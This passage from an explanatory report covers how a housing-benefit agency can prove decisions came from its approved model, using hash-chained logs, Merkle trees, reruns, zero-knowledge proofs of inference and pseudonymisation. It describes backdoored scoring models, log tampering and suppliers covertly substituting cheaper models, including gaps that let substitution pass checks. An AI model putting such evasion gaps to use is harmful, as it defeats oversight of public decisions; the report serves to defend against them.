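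The NCSC recommends designing the wider system to limit the harm if somebody attacks the model, for example by adding fixed rules outside it. One such rule could count how many claims the software grants, which is normally about 600 of the 800 the agency receives each day. If somebody raised the threshold to 75, the software would grant about 24 fewer claims a day, only twice the usual random variation of about 12. Over a five-day week, the shortfall would be about 120 claims, compared with a usual variation of about 27. If the mix of claims is otherwise steady, a weekly count would reveal the change even if every attestation report looked correct. It would not reveal the landlord's 20 extra claims a year, which are far too few to show up.

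## Records and proofs that tie a decision to the approved model

Months after a decision, a claimant or a court may want to know whether the approved model made it. By then the agency has restarted its servers many times and may have replaced the model. An attestation report shows which software the hardware loaded, but the agency also needs to record each decision in a form that its own staff can't alter without detection.

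### One rule, fixed in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard for such records called procedural regularity. A public body meets it by announcing a set of rules and applying them consistently. The body must fix the rules before it knows whom they will affect, and anyone with the rules and the inputs must be able to reproduce a decision. If a decision depends on chance, no interested party may control the outcome.

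Applying the same rule to everybody would offer little protection if the body could choose the rule late. A corrupt tax office could pick the people it wants to audit, guess what their returns will contain and write a selection rule to catch them. It could then apply that rule to everybody.

Publishing the program and all the data would let outsiders check, but it would also expose private records and help cheats avoid detection. Publication also does not prove that the body ran the published program. Kroll and colleagues note that election officials in many American jurisdictions used updated voting software instead of the version the authorities had certified.

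Their protocol relies on commitments. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. A common way to make one is to add a long random number to the file and publish the hash of both together. To open the commitment later, the agency reveals the file and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. For Ms Brandt's claim, the protocol would work like this:

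1. In January, the agency publishes commitment A, to its model, in an official gazette.
2. In March, it decides her claim and publishes commitment B, to her inputs, and commitment C, to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the decision in C. The proof reveals nothing else about any of them.
4. If she goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open all three commitments.

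The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Incomes up to 5,000, rents up to 2,000, 600 possible months at an address and six possible mismatch counts give 36 billion combinations. A graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so without the random number an outsider could recover Ms Brandt's details in less than a minute.

Decisions that involve chance need an extra step. The US State Department draws lots for 50,000 visas a year. Its program took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw to check it, and programming errors led the department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random numbers from one recorded value, called a seed. The department would create the seed by combining a number it had committed to in advance with others drawn at a public ceremony.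 An agency that picks claims for inspection at random could do the same. Insiders have rigged such draws. In 2015, an Iowa court sentenced an employee of an American lottery association to ten years for a fraud that involved installing software on the computer that drew the numbers.

### What the protocol leaves out

If the agency lowers the weight on rent share for Ms Brandt alone, it can't produce a valid proof that the model in A gave the result in C. Without the proof in step 3, a dishonest agency could publish a meaningless commitment and later refuse to open it. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved, though not how.

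The protocol doesn't prevent bad rules, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, and Robodebt could have passed every step. It also doesn't check whether the inputs are true. If somebody edited Ms Brandt's tax record the night before, commitment B would lock in the false figure. Nor does the protocol rule out missing or invented cases. A lottery operator could add fictitious entrants and give their winning places to friends. Proving that this didn't happen takes additional methods borrowed from secure voting.

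In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) more broadly criticise research that concentrates on models, though not this protocol in particular. They regard a decision as a process that starts when somebody commissions the system and continues through its effects on people and any later investigation. Many faults arise outside the model, for example in its purpose or its users' assumptions. Organisations often have no records of these things because nobody expected a reviewer to need them. At the housing-benefit agency, the three commitments would show that a threshold of 70 applied to Ms Brandt, but not who proposed it or which test results they had seen.

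This is a good reason to keep more records, but those records also need protection from editing. The agency can commit to an approval memo as easily as to a model. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because irrelevant material can bury what a reviewer needs and large logs create privacy risks.

According to *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022), many government systems don't store the rules and data behind their outputs, so staff have to reconstruct a decision by hand when somebody challenges it. Public bodies that use such systems should start with an ordinary log, even where no law requires one, and add commitments later.

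### A log entry for Ms Brandt

The agency's software could write the following entry when it grants her claim. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 39,614 |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 |
| Model | Root hash of the approved manifest: 6ad1…90e3 |
| Inputs | Hash of her form, the fetched records, her features and a random number: d27f…4b18 |
| Output | 74, granted |
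| Previous entry | Hash of entry 39,613: 0b9c…e7a5 |

The entry contains no income or address. The agency keeps those in its case database with the random number, and can later use the input hash to show that nobody has changed them. If a server had loaded an old model from a backup, the model hash would be different.

The link to the previous entry exposes changes to the log itself. If somebody changes the output of entry 39,614 to "68, to an official", the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 39,615. To hide this, they would have to update the hash stored in entry 39,615 and in every entry after it. An administrator can write a script that does this for a whole year's entries in about a second. The links therefore protect the log only if somebody outside the agency knows what the latest hash should be.

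An entry can also be false from the start, because altered software could compute a score of 68 and record the approved model's hash next to it. Signing each entry in a trusted execution environment, as with the scores, makes this harder. Rerunning the case provides a second check.

### A hash tree with four entries

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor must recompute every link from that entry to the latest one. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Suppose the log has four entries, one each for claims E, B and F from the earlier table and one for Ms Brandt, and an administrator changes only hers.

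| Hash | Computed from | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Claim E: 88, granted | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| H2 | Claim B: 71, granted | b940 | b940 |
| H3 | Ms Brandt: 74, granted | 2f6d | **51b8** |
| H4 | Claim F: 60, to an official | e835 | e835 |
| H12 | H1 and H2 | 40aa | 40aa |
| H34 | H3 and H4 | 9d17 | **0e4c** |
| Root | H12 and H34 | c6f2 | **83d9** |

The administrator can replace the old values with the new ones, so that all the agency's records agree on the new root, 83d9. But if the agency sent the original root, c6f2, to the national audit office on the evening of the decision, the audit office will see that the two differ. Without that outside copy, nobody could tell which root was the original.

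The outside holder could also be an ombudsman, a court or a newspaper. It's safer to have two holders. If a dishonest agency gave one root to the audit office and another to a court, they could detect this by comparing roots, without seeing any claims.

To prove to a court that Ms Brandt's entry is genuine, the agency hands over the entry, H4 and H12. The court computes H3, H34 and the root, then compares the root with the audit office's copy. The court learns nothing about the other three claimants. A tree with a year's 200,000 decisions has 18 levels, so the proof needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

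Until the agency sends the root, somebody can change the entries undetected. If it sends one at six in the evening, the entry for a decision made at nine that morning is vulnerable for nine hours. Sending a root every ten minutes would reduce this to ten minutes at most and take almost no extra resources.

Software could also decide a claim and never log it. The payment system can require proof of a log entry before paying, but this doesn't help someone whose claim has vanished. The agency should therefore give every applicant a numbered receipt, and the auditors should check that each receipt has a log entry.

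### Running the case again

An auditor can test a log entry by repeating the decision. They hash the stored inputs and compare the result with the hash in the entry, check the archived model against its manifest, and then run the model on a separate computer. If the model gives 68 but the log has 74, a different model made the decision or somebody changed the output.

The agency can rerun all 200,000 claims through the approved model in seconds because the formula has only four weights. The rerun will reveal all 20 of the landlord's altered decisions if the hidden bonus is only in an altered copy of the model, but none if the approved model already contained the bonus.

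The rerun has to use exactly the same inputs as the original decision. If the software takes today's date from the computer's clock, a rerun in September will give Ms Brandt 14 months at her address instead of 8, and a score of 77. If the tax office has corrected her income since March, using the current record will also give the wrong score. The agency therefore has to store the date, the fetched records and the versions of its software libraries with each case.

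### Why language models give different answers

A language model may give different answers when it processes the same payslip twice, partly because the software often chooses each word, or part of a word, at random from several likely candidates. The agency can set the software to always choose the most likely candidate, or store the seed as in the visa lottery. Answers can still differ because computers round the results of calculations.

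Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics cards keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

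In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching. A server processes users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The programs on the graphics card add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes their finding that the same problem affects models running on ordinary processors.

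Rewriting the programs that run a model so that they add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, can make its answers repeatable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different answers before this change and matching answers after it, with a slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the widely used servers vLLM and SGLang have since adopted this approach, and describes an alternative with less slowdown. The server answers in the usual way, checks the answer under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs. This slows only the requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead control how the server groups requests.

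A fixed scoring formula always gives the same output for the same inputs. Andrews objected that machine-learning systems don't always do this, which puts them at odds with the rule of law. For language models, repeatability is now largely a question of engineering and cost, but *BlockLock* notes that current serving systems generally don't provide it. An agency has to ask for repeatable outputs and test for them.

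The housing-benefit agency can avoid batching because one graphics card is fast enough to process a day's documents one claim at a time and repeat the work overnight. Both runs should use the same type of card and the same software. The agency should also log the figures that the language model extracts, such as a rent of 900, so that it can rerun the scoring formula exactly even if the model's wording varies.

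### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

To rerun a decision, someone must see the model and the claimant's data. A zero-knowledge proof lets anybody check the decision without seeing either. This helps when the agency must keep a fraud model secret, but an auditor who is allowed to see everything gains little from it.

To build such a proof, software scales fractions up to whole numbers and rewrites the model's calculation as a list of equations. For Ms Brandt, one equation covers the multiplication that gives 30 points for rent, and another covers the addition that gives 74. The agency, as the prover, commits to all the numbers. The protocol then multiplies the error in each equation by a random number and adds up the results. The total is zero if every equation holds, and almost certainly not zero if any equation is false. The random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the prover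 can't choose its figures to suit them. Further steps let the verifier check the total without seeing the committed numbers or repeating the whole calculation.

These systems replace every number with its remainder after division by a large prime, so different numbers can appear to match. If the prime were 61, for example, claim scores of 13 and 74 would leave the same remainder, and a dishonest prover could pass off one score as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of the values in each equation, so that an equation holds for the remainders only if it also holds for the original numbers.

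The largest model in published work grew from 13 billion weights in 2024 to 400 billion in November 2026, when Anthropic and academic partners released a system called FlashProve.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
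| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, an early language model | One inference | About 22 s on an ordinary processor | Not given | Solberg |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | Solberg |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches | 18.8 MB | Pogorelec |

A token is a word or part of a word. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which compares zkLLM with a much faster method that it proposes. The faster method opens only the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes milliseconds but could easily miss a change to a few weights elsewhere.

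FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so a proof takes less computing than you would expect from the total number of weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the system took 72 to 94 times as much computing per graphics card as ordinary inference, and that checking a proof took about 17 seconds. The developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

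By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one output token, the most likely next one. Solberg, who built the competing system, Sable, points out that FlashProve would also accept a reply that someone had cut short. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply but are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. An agency handling 800 claims a day would reach that number in 25 working days.

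Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. With Sable, the modified model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. An agency that relies on these proofs has to approve and test the modified model and make its decisions with it, because the proofs don't cover the original model's output.

In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure. That September, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it studied sold proofs of inference, and judged that such proofs required too much computing for the largest models. FlashProve has since shown that these proofs are possible for a very large model, but they take 72 times the usual computing, so few suppliers will offer them for every request.

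### Which government models are small enough

Public bodies seldom publish the size of their models, but the type of model is a good indication. Current proof systems can easily handle scoring formulas and small decision trees, which need very few calculations, as well as neural networks with a few million weights. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the proof for an image classifier with 15 million weights once took 88.3 seconds per image and takes 2.2 seconds with a newer system, zkPyTorch. At that speed, an agency could prove 800 decisions in half an hour.

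Decisions by a language model that reads documents are harder to prove. If each of the 800 claims involved 4,096 tokens and the agency used Sable with a 32-billion-weight model, one graphics card would need about 20.5 hours to produce each day's proofs. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, this would cost about $51 a day. The proofs would take up 113 gigabytes a day, but the agency could delete each one once an auditor had checked it. This is affordable for decisions as important as housing benefit, provided that the model's weights are public.

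For most agencies, I would fund the log and nightly reruns first, because they cost far less and let anyone permitted to see the data detect the same alterations.

### Models behind a supplier's interface

If the agency sends its documents to a supplier's language model over the internet, it has no model file to hash. As Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*, the supplier could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists other ways to save money, including rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers and reusing an old answer to a similar request. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that the tampering could also come from a routing service between the customer and the developer, or from an attacker who changes the text in transit.

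Researchers have tried to detect substitution from the answers alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, at Stanford, compared 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 with the weights that Meta had released. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of the original. Compression or a software error could also explain the differences, so they don't prove deceit. In 2025, Cai and colleagues at Berkeley found that tests based only on text worked poorly against subtle changes, and against suppliers who swapped models for a random share of requests. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many suppliers don't disclose them.

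Occasional substitution is hard to catch because few tests reach the wrong model. Suppose a supplier uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, so that it reads the documents for eight claims a day, and this model misreads one in ten of the documents that the proper model reads correctly. Each test document then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the swap. After 1,000 tests, the agency has a 63% chance of having seen at least one such error, and the error would look like an ordinary mistake.

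Better methods compare numerical traces of the supplier's calculation with a rerun, but Song notes that the verifier needs the model's weights. An agency can choose an open-weight model and rent a second machine to repeat a sample of requests. For secret models, Song proposes proofs that check randomly chosen parts of the original calculation. These proofs are designed to catch suppliers who save on computing. With the default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Changing Ms Brandt's income from 1,500 to 1,800 takes only a token or two, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

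The agency should therefore log the full request, the response and the model name that the supplier reported, and check important figures against another source. It can also ask the supplier for signed receipts, though Song objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A receipt can't prove that the supplier ran the right model, but it would help the agency in court if other evidence later showed that the supplier had run a different one.

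### Finding the decisions to redo

Suppose an engineer discovers on 17 April that the scoring server has been using a weight of 40 on rent share instead of 50. The intruder may also have altered the agency's log and case records, so the agency first checks them against the roots at the audit office. A department recovering from an intrusion like the one at the DWP could use the same check to find out whether anyone had changed its stored decisions.

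If the altered model came from a different file, its hash appears in the log, and a search for that hash gives the first and last affected entries. If somebody changed the weight in memory, the entries may still contain the approved hash. In that case, the agency has to rerun every claim since the last date it can trust and look for scores that differ.

In this example, the change lasted ten working days and affected 8,000 claims. The lower weight took about six points off a typical score. The agency reruns all the claims with the approved model and sorts them by outcome.

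| Approved model's result | What happened | Claims | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | The software granted the claim | 5,710 | Corrects the stored score |
| Granted | An official granted the claim later | 240 | Compensates the claimant for any loss from the delay |
| Granted | An official refused the claim | 50 | Asks another official to decide again |
| To an official | An official decided | 2,000 | Reviews the refusals |

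The altered model didn't change where the claims in the last row went, but the officials saw scores that were too low, which may have influenced some of their refusals.

When tampering has raised scores, the agency will find that it paid some people by mistake. Officials should review each case before the agency asks for money back. Robodebt sent repayment demands automatically, and Andrews reports that the Australian government later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts in a settlement worth about 1.2 billion Australian dollars.

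A backdoor in the approved model casts doubt on every decision made since the model went into service, possibly 200,000 in a year. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the case records for it and redo only the matching claims, by hand or with a clean model. Otherwise, the log will only show them which decisions the model made. If a tax record was forged, investigators need to find every decision that used it, which they can do quickly if the agency has indexed its stored inputs by source and version.

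All of this depends on the agency keeping the inputs until the time for appeals has passed. It can then delete them along with the random numbers. The hashes can stay in the log so that the tree still matches its root, and they no longer reveal anything about the claimants.

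## How pseudonymisation works

The housing-benefit agency keeps thousands of old claims for testing its model and many more for rerunning decisions. The engineers, auditors and suppliers who use these records need details such as a claimant's rent of 900 and income of 1,500, but seldom need to know that she is Ms Brandt. Pseudonymisation lets them work with the record without learning whose it is. It mainly protects confidentiality, but it can also make it harder for an insider to find and tamper with a particular person's record.

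### The legal definition

Article 4(5) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that it "can no longer be attributed to a specific data subject" (the person the data describes) without additional information. To do this, an organisation has to change the data, keep the additional information separate, and take measures to enforce this separation, according to *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

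To pseudonymise the record, the agency deletes Ms Brandt's name and replaces her identity number with a pseudonym such as P-58213. This may not be enough, because the definition applies to the whole record. If the record still contains her address, someone could identify her from it without knowing what P-58213 stands for.

The additional information is anything that can link the data back to a claimant, such as a table of pseudonyms, a secret key or the original records. The agency could keep it on a separate server run by another team. If the table is stored next to the data and the same people can open both, the agency has replaced the claimants' names but hasn't pseudonymised the data in the legal sense.

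The measures include access rights, staff training and a log of every request to reverse a pseudonym. The team that holds the table can still identify a claimant when there is a good reason. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) gives the example of a medical advice app whose quality-control staff see only pseudonymised data. If they find that a patient received wrong advice, they send the pseudonym and a message to another team, which looks up the patient and passes the message on.

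Anonymisation removes this way of re-identifying people. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, in which nobody can identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Destroying the table would not necessarily make the agency's records anonymous, because the rents, incomes and dates in them may still identify people. The agency also can't anonymise its only copy of a claim while an appeal is possible, since it has to know whose decision to correct.

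### Lookup tables, keyed hashes and encryption

The simplest way to make a pseudonym is to draw a random value and store it in a table next to the person's identity number. Because the value is random, nobody can work out the person's identity from the pseudonym alone. But the table grows with every new claimant, and a thief who copies it can identify everyone in it.

A keyed hash combines the identity number with a secret key and hashes the result. The same number and key always give the same pseudonym, so the agency has to protect one short key instead of a large table. Encryption also uses a key, but anyone with the right key can decrypt the pseudonym directly.

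| Method | Who can reverse a pseudonym | When two offices can link their records |
|---|---|---|
| Random lookup table | Anyone with the table | When both use the same table |
| Keyed hash | Anyone with the key, by trying possible identity numbers | When both use the same key |
| Encryption that always gives the same result | Anyone with the decryption key | When both use the same key |
| Encryption with fresh random numbers each time | Anyone with the decryption key | Only after decrypting the pseudonyms |

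*Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection* (Limniotis, 2026) classifies keyed hashes as irreversible because even the key holder can only test whether a given identity number matches a given pseudonym. In practice, if identity numbers are short, the key holder can still find the number behind a pseudonym by testing every possible one. An agency that wants to prevent its own staff from doing this has to destroy the key.

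Encryption suits an agency that often needs to recover the original number. Format-preserving encryption turns a nine-digit number into another nine-digit number, so old software with a nine-digit field can store the pseudonym. With public-key encryption, one organisation can create pseudonyms that only another can reverse. The EDPB generally prefers one-way functions such as keyed hashes, but suggests weighing the effort of guarding a lookup table against the table's resistance to advances in code-breaking. The table may justify that effort when records must stay pseudonymous for decades.

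### Why a plain hash of an identity number fails

An attacker can recover identity numbers hashed without a key by guessing them, just as an outsider could guess the contents of a commitment made without a random number. Some organisations nevertheless assume that nobody can reverse these hashes. Suppose the agency hashes nine-digit numbers this way and sends the file to its software supplier. An employee there could use a current graphics card to hash all billion possible numbers in less than a second, then look up every claimant in the file.

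Real identity numbers can be even easier to guess. The Dutch citizen service number has nine digits, but the last is a check digit calculated from the others, which leaves only about 91 million valid numbers. Someone who knows Ms Brandt's number needs to compute only one hash to find her record.

Adding a random value to each number before hashing doesn't help if the value is in the same file, because the attacker can add it too. A deliberately slow hash function, like those websites use to store passwords, only delays the attacker. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor core would need about three years to try a billion numbers, but a thousand rented cores would need 28 hours.

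A secret key blocks the search because the attacker would have to guess the key as well. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A million graphics cards, each trying ten billion keys a second, would take about a million billion years to try them all. The key has to be random, and the EDPB warns against using something like the date on which the agency created the pseudonyms. An attacker who knew the decade would have only about 3,650 dates to try.

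### Linking records from two offices

The agency may want to check declared incomes by comparing its pseudonymised claims with pseudonymised tax records. Ms Brandt then needs the same pseudonym in both sets.

The two offices could share a key. The EDPB generally advises against this, because a thief can then steal the key from either office, and each office can identify people in the other's records. Replacing a compromised key also takes more coordination.

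A trusted service can create the pseudonyms instead. Each office sends it identity numbers and temporary record numbers, but no rents or incomes. The service returns a pseudonym for each record number, and the offices attach the pseudonyms to their records and delete the record numbers. The service still learns who is in each file. To avoid this, the offices can first hash the identity numbers with a key they share. The service can then hash the results with its own key, so that reversing a pseudonym takes both keys.

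Linking records is also a risk, because a combined record contains more details that could identify someone. The agency should therefore reuse a pseudonym only as widely as its purpose requires. A person pseudonym stays the same in all of Ms Brandt's dealings with the agency. A relationship pseudonym covers one role, so she has one as a claimant and another if she also works for the agency. A transaction pseudonym covers a single claim and is the safest choice for a test set in which claims don't need to be linked.

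### Austria's sector identifiers

Austria applies this principle to its whole administration. Its government databases identify people by a sector-specific personal identifier, known by its German abbreviation bPK. Under section 9 of the E-Government Act (JUSLINE, *§ 9 E-GovG Bereichsspezifisches Personenkennzeichen (bPK)*), each identifier works only within one area of government activity, such as tax or housing.

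The calculation starts with the person's number in the central register of residents. A special authority encrypts this number with a secret key to produce the base number. Software then adds a sector code to the base number and hashes the result. The table shows these steps for an invented resident, using made-up, shortened values.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Number in the register of residents | 000123456789 |
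| Base number | Zk3v…Q9w== |
| Text to hash for building and housing (BW) | Zk3v…Q9w==+urn:publicid:gv.at:cdid+BW |
| Housing identifier | r8Tn…4Lc= |
| Text to hash for taxes (SA) | Zk3v…Q9w==+urn:publicid:gv.at:cdid+SA |
| Tax identifier | e1Wy…7Hk= |

The two identifiers have no visible connection, so a clerk with a copy of both databases can't match the resident by identifier alone.

This last step uses a hash without a key. It is much safer than hashing a nine-digit number because an outsider can't guess the base number. But anyone who obtains a resident's base number can calculate their identifiers in every sector, so the Act tightly restricts the storage and use of base numbers. According to JUSLINE's *§ 12 E-GovG Schutz der Stammzahl natürlicher Personen*, organisations may store them permanently only in encrypted form, and calculating identifiers must not leave a copy of the base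 number behind. Under section 6, which JUSLINE also reproduces, software that receives a base number may use it only to calculate sector identifiers.

Arne Tauber's program code for Austrian e-government uses the hash function SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2017 that they could create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and security agencies have been phasing the function out. That weakness doesn't let anyone work back from a sector identifier to the base number. The authority may no longer use SHA-1, so an office that connects to the system should check the current specification. JUSLINE's *§ 13 E-GovG Weitere Garantien zum Schutz von bPK* requires an irreversible calculation, which a newer hash function would also provide.

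Offices in different sectors sometimes need a lawful way to exchange data. Suppose the housing office needs a resident's tax record. It can store the resident's tax identifier only in encrypted form, and the tax office holds the decryption key. The housing office sends the encrypted identifier with its request, and the tax office decrypts it and finds the record. An office that regularly sends data to another sector applies for these identifiers using the Stammzahlenregisterbehörde's form *Ausstattung mit verschlüsselten bereichsspezifischen Personenkennzeichen (vbPK)* (2024) and fills out a separate copy for each authority and sector.

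This protection depends on strong encryption. Tauber's code contains a public RSA key for the electronic delivery service that is only 1024 bits long, which is no longer safe. If an office still used such a key, an attacker who broke it could read the encrypted identifiers and link records across sectors.

The Austrian scheme depends heavily on the register authority. It holds the key that turns residents' numbers into base numbers, so it could calculate the identifiers of all nine million or so residents for any sector within seconds. Without the resident's electronic identity, only this authority may create sector identifiers, according to section 10 in JUSLINE. This restriction makes misuse easier to trace, but an attacker who took over the authority's systems could link people's records across the whole administration.

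### Polymorphic pseudonyms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands uses a different method in BSNk, a government service that supplies pseudonyms for electronic logins. It relies on polymorphic pseudonyms, which are encrypted identifiers that an intermediary can convert for each recipient without reading them.

To show the arithmetic with small numbers, suppose a person's identifier is 20 and the decryption key is 7. The encryption software picks a random number, 3, and produces the pair 3 and 41, where 41 = 20 + 3 × 7. The holder of the key gets the identifier back by calculating 41 − 3 × 7 = 20.

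The intermediary, called a transcryptor, doesn't have the key. For the housing office, it multiplies both numbers by a secret factor, 4, and gets 12 and 164. These decrypt to 164 − 12 × 7 = 80, which is the person's housing pseudonym. For the tax office, it uses a factor of 5 and gets 15 and 205, which decrypt to 205 − 15 × 7 = 100. The transcryptor has created two different pseudonyms without seeing the identifier or either pseudonym.

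The real scheme replaces these numbers with points on an elliptic curve, so that anyone can encrypt an identifier but nobody can work out the decryption key or the secret factors from the results. The transcryptor also changes the encryption so that only the intended recipient's key can decrypt each pseudonym. Each encryption uses a new random number, so the encrypted versions look different, but a recipient who decrypts them always gets the same pseudonym for the same person.

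Polymorphic pseudonyms spread trust more widely than the Austrian identifiers, because the organisation that converts them doesn't have to see anybody's identity. Each recipient can also have its own pseudonyms, while Austrian offices in the same sector share theirs. However, the software is more complicated and there are more keys to manage. The scheme still has sensitive points. Limniotis notes that a registration authority can connect identifiers with their encrypted versions, and that a master decryption key exists, though the design keeps it unused in secure hardware.

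### Choosing the pseudonymisation domain

An agency has to decide which people its pseudonyms should prevent from identifying claimants. The EDPB calls these people, together with the computers and information available to them, the pseudonymisation domain. Staff who are allowed to reverse the pseudonyms are outside it.

The choice of domain determines how much the agency has to change its records.

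| Domain | What people in it may know | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Five auditors on a closed server | Details about claimants they know personally | Replace identifiers and block access to other databases |
| The staff of a software supplier | Public records and the supplier's other data | Also remove details that the supplier doesn't need |
| Anyone who might steal the file | Anything online or in earlier leaks | Also round or remove details that identify people in combination |

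A small domain lets the auditors work with exact figures, but the protection ends if somebody copies the file to a laptop and takes it home. The agency needs to stop pseudonymised records from leaving the domain and additional information from entering it. A contract with the supplier can help only if the agency enforces it.

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, points out that the organisation decides whom its pseudonymisation should guard against, and that the remaining risk is likely to be higher if it leaves out external attackers. An agency could therefore describe its data as pseudonymised even if the pseudonyms would hardly hinder a thief trying to identify people. Auditors should ask the agency whom its pseudonymisation is meant to guard against.

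The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB invited comments until 14 March 2025, and in June 2026 its website still listed only the consultation version.

### Finding people from the remaining details

Pseudonyms protect only the identifiers they replace. The agency's model needs Ms Brandt's rent, income and months at her address, and her landlord knows two of these. If he saw the pseudonymised file and found only one claim from her postcode district with a rent of 900 and eight months at the address, he would learn her income without needing a key or table to reverse the pseudonym.

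Quasi-identifiers are details that can identify a person in combination. Suppose the file gives each claimant's postcode district (500 possibilities), year of birth (60) and household size (5). That makes 150,000 possible combinations for 200,000 claims. If the claims came from different people spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else shared Ms Brandt's combination would be about 26%. If the file also placed each claimant in one of 100 rent levels, the chance would rise to almost 99%.

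Claimants aren't spread evenly across household types and places. Many are single tenants in large cities, while a family of eight in a small village stands out. The average risk of re-identification can therefore hide a serious risk for a few people.

In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Defenders of data sharing replied that published files usually cover only a sample of the population, so a record that looks like a match may belong to somebody else with the same details.

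Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested that answer in *Nature Communications* in 2019. They built a statistical model that learns from a sample how often combinations of details occur, then estimates the chance that a match is correct. They calculated that 15 demographic details would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even an incomplete one. This holds only if the attacker already knows all 15 details accurately. Few strangers would, but a former partner or another government office might know most of them.

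Very large datasets protect people's identities less than one might expect. In 2021, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated that four known places and times would single out 93% of people in a location dataset covering 60 million. In 2025, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a formula for predicting how the accuracy of identification methods changes as the population grows. An agency could use such a formula to judge whether the results of a test on a few thousand records would hold for a national file.

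The agency can make its records less precise. If it keeps only the postcode district and the decade of birth, there are 3,000 combinations and an average of 67 claims in each. These records are enough for a report on which districts receive the most benefit, but not for rerunning the scoring formula, which needs the exact rent and income. To rerun the formula, the agency has to keep the exact figures and strictly limit who sees them. It can still remove anything the formula doesn't use, such as the date of birth.

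Free text needs separate treatment because a note describing the claimant as "the pharmacist's widow at number 12" identifies her however good the pseudonym is.

### When pseudonymised data counts as personal data

If a supplier receives pseudonymised claims but no key, it may be unable to identify anyone. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, in which one of the questions was whether the GDPR still applies to a copy like the supplier's.

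The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It gave each comment a unique code and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the comments to the people who made them, according to IAPP's *What's in a name*. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

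Wery (2025) reports in *Pseudonymisation* that the Court ruled that pseudonymised data can stop being personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying people. But the Court rejected the SRB's argument that this freed it from having to tell people about Deloitte, the recipient. The duty to inform people arose when the SRB collected their comments, and at that point the SRB knew who they were.

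The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling to other situations. If a supplier analyses the claims on the agency's instructions, the agency's knowledge counts, so the supplier is handling personal data even if it can't identify anyone. If an independent research institute decides for itself how to use the records, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying people. They also count as personal data for the institute if it is likely to pass them to somebody who might be able to identify people. A contract clause forbidding identification is not equivalent to a legal ban.

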